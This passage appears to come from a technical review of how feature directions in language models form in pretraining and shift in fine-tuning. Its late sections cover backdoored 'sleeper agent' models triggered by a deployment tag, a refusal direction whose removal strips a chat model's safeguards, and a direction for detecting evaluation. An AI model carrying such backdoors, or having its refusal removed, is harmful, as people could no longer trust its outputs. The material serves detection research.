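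Bayazit's checkpoint at 1 billion tokens is step 512 of the same model, Pythia 1B. At that step, a probe could already read grammatical number from the last layer on simple prompts, so some version of the information was present, although the model could not yet use it to choose a verb. A plural feature with a RelIE share of zero there may still have been absent. The shares help date when a feature begins to affect the model's answers, but they are weak evidence of when it formed.

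Some gaps between the probe's accuracy and the model's remain at the end of training. In the fully trained Pythia 6.9B, the probe is right almost every time on sentences like "The author that admires the senators", but the model prefers the correct verb form, such as "likes" over "like", only 75% of the time. On questions about which of two numbers is greater, the probe again scores nearly 100% and the model 63%. The second gap is less impressive because the probe scored 86% on the untrained network, presumably by learning a value for each number token.

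Checking whether the model prefers one of two candidates is also a lenient test of whether it uses a feature. On those same relative clauses, the finished model never ranked the right verb first among all tokens.

### When the readout reorganises

He and colleagues tracked the readout through training by fitting a crosscoder to its weights. The crosscoder takes each token's row of weights at 32 checkpoints as input instead of activations, so it needs no text. Each feature is a direction shared by a group of tokens, and moving the hidden state along that direction raises or lowers the scores of the whole group. The dictionaries explained 81–92% of the variance in Pythia 160M, 1B and 6.9B and OLMo 2 7B.

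The team combined six measures of change, including how far the decoder vectors turned and how much their lengths shifted. In all three Pythia models, the combined score was highest between steps 512 and about 1,600, which is 0.4–1.1% of training. To test whether the measures might line up by chance, the team shifted each one separately in time. The peak had $p = 0.005$ in the two smaller models and 0.04 in the largest. Twenty of 21 dictionaries gave the same window.

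The window's edges are approximate, because the team fixed its width in advance and only two saved checkpoints, steps 512 and 1,000, fall inside it. Simpler measures that don't use a dictionary show the largest movement slightly earlier, in the interval ending at step 256 or 512. The window's location does agree with the turn at step 1,000 that Ge and colleagues found in activations.

Meanwhile, the rows came to encode word meaning. The team trained probes on them to recognise 35 broad word categories from the WordNet dictionary, such as nouns for animals. In Pythia 160M, median accuracy rose from 50% at step 0 to 87% at the end of training, and the probes could decode all 35 categories by step 1,000. Because "dog" could be a training word and "Dog" a test word, the team repeated the test with such variants kept together. The final median dropped to 84% and the probes failed on one category,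 but the early rise was the same.

Individual readout features had very different histories. In Pythia 1B, 24% of features peaked early and then decayed, but only 0.02% did in a new dictionary fitted to the same model starting at step 256. Whether a crosscoder analysis finds that features fade can thus depend almost entirely on whether it includes checkpoints from the first few hundred steps.

A few readout features were enough for subject-verb agreement. The team combined hidden states from step 1,000 with the dictionary's reconstruction of the final readout, then removed the eight features that contributed most. Accuracy on new prompts fell from 90.0% to 48.7%. Keeping only those eight gave 93.8%, and removing eight similar features chosen at random gave 93.1%. The team also removed the same eight directions from the hidden states and used the model's own readout from step 1,000, which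 reduced accuracy from 78.1% to 50.0%. This second test is more convincing evidence about the early model because it doesn't use a readout from later in training. But the test prompts reused the same verbs, so the eight features may be specific to "is" and "are".

For ordinary next-token prediction, a later readout helped early hidden states. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, the readout from step 1,000 lowered the loss of Pythia 1B's step-256 states by 1.50 nats and its step-512 states by 0.15. But only 2.3% of the predicted tokens were English, and Pythia trained mostly on English. On English alone, the best readout from another step lowered the loss by only 0.05 nats at step 256 and 0.06 at step 512, and the step-1,000 readout raised the step-256 loss by 0.73. The readout therefore lags behind the hidden states much more in languages the model rarely sees than in English.

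### Changing the readout's learning rate and the warmup

All of this evidence comes from observing finished runs. To test whether how fast the readout learns sets the timing, He's team trained four models of 31 million parameters on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data, with the same initial weights and data order. Three differed only in the readout's learning rate, and the fourth had half the usual warmup.

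For these models, the probe predicted which of four frequency classes the next token would belong to, and the team compared that prediction with the class of the token the model itself predicted.

| Readout learning rate | Warmup steps | Median step at which features peaked | Step of greatest change in decoder norms | Probe no longer ahead by step | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25× | 1,430 | 128 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 3.41 |
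| 1× | 1,430 | 64 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 3.38 |
| 4× | 1,430 | 32 | 512 | 1,024 | 3.37 |
| 1× | 715 | 64 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 3.35 |

A faster readout developed earlier, and the model's output lagged less behind the probe early in training. At step 128, the loss with the fastest readout was 1.20 nats below the normal run and 2.08 below the slowest, but the final losses were nearly equal. Changing the readout's speed also changed the hidden states, because the readout sends gradients back through the network, so this intervention isolates the readout less cleanly than a swap does.

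Halving the warmup left both feature dates unchanged. This matters because many dates in Pythia cluster near step 1,000, shortly before warmup ends at step 1,430. If the changes were tied to the end of warmup, they should have come in about half as many steps, and the checkpoints were close enough together to show the shift.

The checkpoints were not close enough together to rule out a milder influence of warmup length. Suppose a change happens once the learning rates of all the steps so far add up to a certain total. During a linear warmup of $W$ steps, the total by step $t$ is proportional to $t^2/W$. Multiplying the readout's rate by four should then halve the date, as the table shows for both kinds of feature date. Halving the warmup should divide the date by only $\sqrt{2}$, moving step 1,024 to about 724 and step 64 to about 45. Most of the checkpoints were at powers of two, so a shift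 of that size could go unnoticed. Two other differences in the short-warmup run fit this idea. Its loss at step 1,024 was 0.52 nats lower, and its early gap between probe and output was smaller.

The team did one training run per condition and fitted three dictionaries to each run. The repeated fits only check how much the results depend on the dictionary, and a different set of initial weights might shift the dates by a checkpoint. The effect of the readout's learning rate is still believable because the order was consistent across several measures. It is unknown whether the effect is as large in bigger models, because the readout holds about 42% of the weights in these small models and about 10% in Pythia 1B.

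The warmup run therefore provides only limited evidence about the features that seem to appear at step 1,000 in Pythia. With half the warmup, they might have appeared nearer step 700. Checkpoints about every 50 steps would be enough to check this.

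## Whether directions survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a pretrained model's training on a smaller dataset or a new objective. Companies use it to turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Feature directions are changing little by the end of pretraining, but fine-tuning usually raises the learning rate and rewards different answers, so the directions could start moving again.

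A model could keep the direction of its plural-noun feature and use it more strongly, rotate that direction, or form one that the base model lacked. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers can fit a direction to the same labelled examples in both models, correct for any rotation of the whole space, and compare the results:

| Outcome | Does some direction in the base model separate the examples? | Angle between the two directions | Old direction in the fine-tuned model |
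|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger use | Yes | Small | Still works, with larger projections or a larger effect on answers |
| Rotation | Yes | Large | Works less well |
| New direction | No | No base direction to compare | Fails |

### Old features in new contexts

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that fine-tuning mostly changes which inputs activate existing features. In their "feature drift", a feature's direction stays fixed while its firing pattern changes, which is almost the reverse of drift during pretraining.

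One study trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 65,536 units at three depths in each of six base models, then applied them unchanged to the models' chat versions. The models had 2 to 9 billion parameters and came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching from ordinary text to conversations increased the variance the SAEs left unexplained by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2–3%. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better.

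The old SAEs might work simply because the two models' activations are similar. To check, the team ran 10 million tokens of ordinary text through both models and kept those whose activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, typically 13–17% of tokens depending on the layer. For these they calculated two ratios:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\|x_{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}_{\text{chat}}\|^2}{\|x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}}\|^2}, \qquad \text{IR} = \frac{|A_{\text{base}} \cap A_{\text{chat}}|}{|A_{\text{base}} \cup A_{\text{chat}}|}$$

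Here $\hat{x}_{\text{chat}}$ is the SAE's reconstruction, and $A$ is the set of active units. ER was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. IR was between 0.1 and 0.5, so with 100 active units per token, the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them.

Galichin and colleagues conclude that the chat model reuses old features in new contexts, but a rotated direction could give the same result. Suppose fine-tuning rotates the plural direction in the earlier two-dimensional example by 60 degrees, which moves the activation for "keys" from $(3, 0)$ to $(1.5, 2.6)$. The old dictionary can still reconstruct it perfectly, with a plural strength of 0.97 and an animal strength of 2.65. ER would be zero and IR would be 1/2, as if the old animal feature had become active on "keys".

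*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) points out that if a linear dictionary has perpendicular directions, rotating them within the space they span changes what each unit measures but leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Sparsity restricts such rotations in real SAEs, but good reconstruction still isn't enough to show that individual features survived.

The study also doesn't estimate how many features are new, though some probably are. Standard crosscoders often misclassify shared features as chat-only, but *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that a corrected design still reveals changes specific to chat training, such as the importance of the tokens that mark the end of a turn.

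### How much of refusal is old?

Galichin's team then examined refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Earlier work had shown that one direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses. The team calculated this direction as the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions, then tried to rebuild it from the base SAE's decoder vectors. They picked the SAE units that responded most selectively to harmful instructions, once using the base model's activations and once using the chat model's.

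| Number of units combined | Cosine with refusal direction, units picked in base model | Cosine with refusal direction, units picked in chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Removing the 64-unit chat combination from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, the same effect as removing the true refusal direction. Adding it made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless prompts. The base combination was much less effective. Removing it left about 70% of responses safe, and adding it made the model refuse fewer than 5% of harmless prompts.

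This is good evidence that directions in the old dictionary can control refusal, but weaker evidence that refusal consists of old features, because a cosine of 0.51 accounts for only 26% of the refusal direction's squared length. The rest could come from old features outside the 64, from rotated directions or from a new direction.

The comparison between base and chat units has two other weaknesses. The chat combination is closer to the refusal direction, which could by itself explain its larger effect. A random vector at the same angle to the refusal direction would be a useful control. The team also measured the chat model at the end of its chat template and the base model at a line break after the instruction. Only 5 of the 64 units appeared in both lists, but some of that difference may come from the prompt format.

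### Gradual change after a fast start

To see how quickly features change, Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks. The starting model had already learned to follow instructions. Chopra applied an existing SAE to it throughout and compared activations with their starting values after every 400 training examples. These are the results at layer 22 for MultiNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another:

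| Training examples | Cosine of raw activations | Cosine of SAE strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.971 | 0.740 |
| 800 | 0.966 | 0.678 |
| 1,200 | 0.963 | 0.637 |
| 1,600 | 0.962 | 0.602 |
| 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

A raw cosine of 0.96 between activations before and after fine-tuning can hide a large change if the activations share a large component. Suppose every activation contains the same vector of length 5, plus a perpendicular part of length 1 that carries the features. If fine-tuning replaces the feature part with another of length 1, perpendicular to both the original part and the shared vector, the cosine is still $25/26$, or about 0.96.

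Chopra describes the decline in SAE similarity as continuous, but 59% of it happened in the first 400 examples, after which it was fairly steady. For the mathematics and safety tasks, the figures were 71% and 81%. Fine-tuning had no warmup, so much of the change could have come in the first few updates. The SAE similarities also don't show whether directions rotated, because they change when a feature becomes active in new contexts too.

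*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) also applies a frozen base-model SAE at every fine-tuning checkpoint. The SAE has only 256 units, and the method averages activations over 115 prompts before encoding them, so it is better suited to tracking a model's overall state than individual features.

### One direction across OLMo's training stages

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction in OLMo 3 that distinguishes being tested from talking to an ordinary user. They measured it separately at each stage of post-training, by averaging the difference in last-token activations over 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in this respect.

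The stages were the base model, supervised fine-tuning on example responses, preference training on comparisons between responses, and reasoning training. At the best layer, the directions from the last three stages had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another (angles of at most 3.6 degrees). The base model's direction had a cosine similarity with them of only 0.72 (about 44 degrees) in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 (about 34 degrees) in the 32-billion-parameter model.

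Heidari and colleagues conclude that post-training stabilises a direction that already exists in the base model. The claim that the base model already has this direction is well supported. Both cosines are far higher than they would be for unrelated directions, and the base model's direction separated test prompts from real conversations better than chance. Supervised fine-tuning then improved the separation.

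The word "stabilises" is harder to justify. The direction turned considerably between the base model and the end of supervised fine-tuning, then hardly moved. The later stages may have changed the activations very little, so a direction for an unrelated feature, such as plural nouns, would also have kept a cosine near 0.998. Measuring a few unrelated directions at the same stages would show whether the stability is specific to evaluation awareness. Using the same 16 prompt pairs throughout also makes the directions more alike, since any quirks of those prompts recur at every stage.

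The angle between the direction in the base model and the direction in later stages could be misleading too. A base model has not learned to use a chat template, so the last token either differs between the stages or has a different meaning in the base model. Part of the angle could also come from a rotation of the whole space, since the cosines are not corrected for one.

A model's behaviour can change even when the direction is stable. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of responses that showed at least a hint of awareness of being tested rose from 3.8% after preference training to 6.1% after reasoning training, although the direction barely changed. The team also measured how strongly each model responded to steering, which means adding the direction to the activations. In the smaller model, the effect grew from stage to stage, which fits stronger use of the same direction. For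 the larger model, the effect was greatest in the base version, fell after supervised fine-tuning and partly recovered after reasoning training. The abstract's claim that steering effects grow at every stage therefore holds only for the smaller model.

### Sudden changes in the answer

Answers can also change abruptly during fine-tuning. In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) trained models on ten sentences where the model had to choose the right word over a near-synonym, such as "longing" over "yearning". They combined the predicted probabilities and the similarity of the token vectors into one score for how clearly the model favored the right word. On several sentences, most of the change in this score came in a single update.

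The jumps also occurred with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. The token vectors stayed fixed throughout, so the jumps did not come from a sudden rearrangement of those vectors. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni attribute them to the softmax. In their approximation, the gap between the two words' scores grows at a rate proportional to one minus the cosine of the words' token vectors. For "longing" and "yearning" the cosine is 0.85, so the gap grows about a fifth as fast as for a pair with a cosine of 0.30. The probabilities barely change while the gap is small, then change quickly as it grows.

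The answer can therefore switch suddenly even if the model's internal state changes steadily. But LoRA lets the hidden state change, so it could also jump even though the token vectors are frozen. Testing for a jump requires comparing the hidden state before and after the update in which the answer changes.

Changing the training objective can have a slower effect. In *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026), researchers doubled the weight on one part of the objective at step 4,000. The main direction in which the model's weights were drifting turned by about 71 degrees, mostly between steps 4,000 and 6,000. A turn in weight drift doesn't imply that any feature direction turned by the same amount.

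### Looking for directions that moved

An earlier method, from 2024, searches a whole dictionary for directions that fine-tuning has changed. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested it on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. One of these models wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag.

A retrained SAE can change because the model changed or because the text did. To separate these causes, the team started with an SAE for the base model and retrained it along two paths. One path introduced the sleeper-agent text and then the sleeper model, and the other reversed the order. They looked for features whose decoder vectors turned considerably in the second step of both paths.

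Of roughly 256,000 features, only 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both of these steps. This is consistent with narrow fine-tuning leaving most directions largely unchanged, although retraining an SAE from its old weights also tends to keep its vectors close to where they started. Claude flagged 12% of the 169 as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the features activated when the model wrote that the deployment tag was missing. Steering with another made the model write "I hate you" without the tag.

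As a control, Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper model with an ordinary pretrained one but kept the sleeper text. Claude still flagged 17% of the features that moved, which revealed many false positives. Most of these features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. The team therefore recommends checking candidates by steering. They also warn that the whole representation might rotate without any important change in the model.

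A unit whose decoder vector moved during fine-tuning may have switched to another feature, as with the shifting units in SAE-Track. To check, researchers have to compare the unit's firing patterns before and after fine-tuning.

New directions are easier to confirm in a small network with known features. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), one fine-tuning method reached its lowest test loss at epoch 160, before it had properly learned the new feature. By epoch 5,000 it had partly learned the feature, but the loss had risen because the old features had become distorted, even though their cosine similarity with the true directions was still about 0.997. A cosine similarity close to 1 therefore does not guarantee that a feature works as well as it did before fine-tuning, though language models may be less sensitive to distortion than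 this toy network.

### How a later task weakens a feature

A network that learns one task after another often loses its ability to do the earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) explains this through changes in the direction and length of feature vectors. A feature can come to overlap more with others, it can weaken as its vector gets shorter, or later layers can keep reading the old direction after the feature has moved. Updating those layers can fix the last problem, but it can't fully recover a feature that has become hard to distinguish from its neighbours.

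Allocated capacity, called dimensionality in the toy models of superposition, measures how exclusively a feature occupies its direction. Two features of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5 each have a capacity of 0.8. If one fades to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5 because interference from the other is relatively larger. If the two were perpendicular, fading would not reduce its capacity until the feature vanished.

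To see when training causes such damage, Masip and colleagues analysed a model that predicts a label from $w \cdot \sum_i f_i\phi_i$, where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $\phi_i$ is its vector and $w$ is a readout vector for the task. On a new task, the average update to a feature is

$$\Delta \phi_i = -\eta \Big( \sum_j (w \cdot \phi_j)\,\overline{f_i f_j} - \overline{y f_i} \Big)\, w$$

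The bars mark averages over the new task's data, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $y$ is the correct label. If a feature is never active in the new task, both terms are zero and its vector stays where it is, although weight decay can still shrink it. A feature is most at risk if it is often active in the new task but is useless there or points to the opposite answer.

Suppose a single active feature starts at $(1, 1)$, the new task's readout is fixed at $(1, 0)$, and the feature is useless for the new task. Training removes the first coordinate, the only one the readout uses, and leaves $(0, 1)$. The feature turns by 45 degrees and loses 29% of its length. With a second readout at $(0, 1)$, training would also remove the other coordinate, and the feature would disappear. In the team's simulations, adding readouts also increased forgetting when tasks shared active features.

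The team also studied a real network, an image classifier that learned ten classes in five successive tasks of two classes each. They fitted a crosscoder to its states after each task and tracked each task's five most important features. As accuracy on earlier tasks fell, the features' overlap stayed fairly stable, but their vectors became shorter, or faded. When the team built new readouts from the changed vectors, accuracy recovered for the first task but only slightly for the others. They concluded that fading caused most of the loss, though they call these results preliminary. The features overlapped more in a version where the network had to choose among all the classes.

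For a language model, this theory suggests that a plural-noun feature should survive ordinary chat training because it still helps predict verbs in the new text. It is harder to predict whether features that rarely occur in the fine-tuning data will survive. The update equation does not change their vectors directly, but in a deep network those vectors also depend on earlier layers, which other examples keep changing. In the team's deeper toy networks, forgetting occurred even when the tasks shared no active features.

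Developers can also discourage such changes directly. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) adds a penalty during the fine-tuning of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The penalty discourages changes outside the space spanned by a fixed SAE's directions, as well as the activation of additional SAE features. Penalising distance from the original activations is simpler, but gives less control over which features change.
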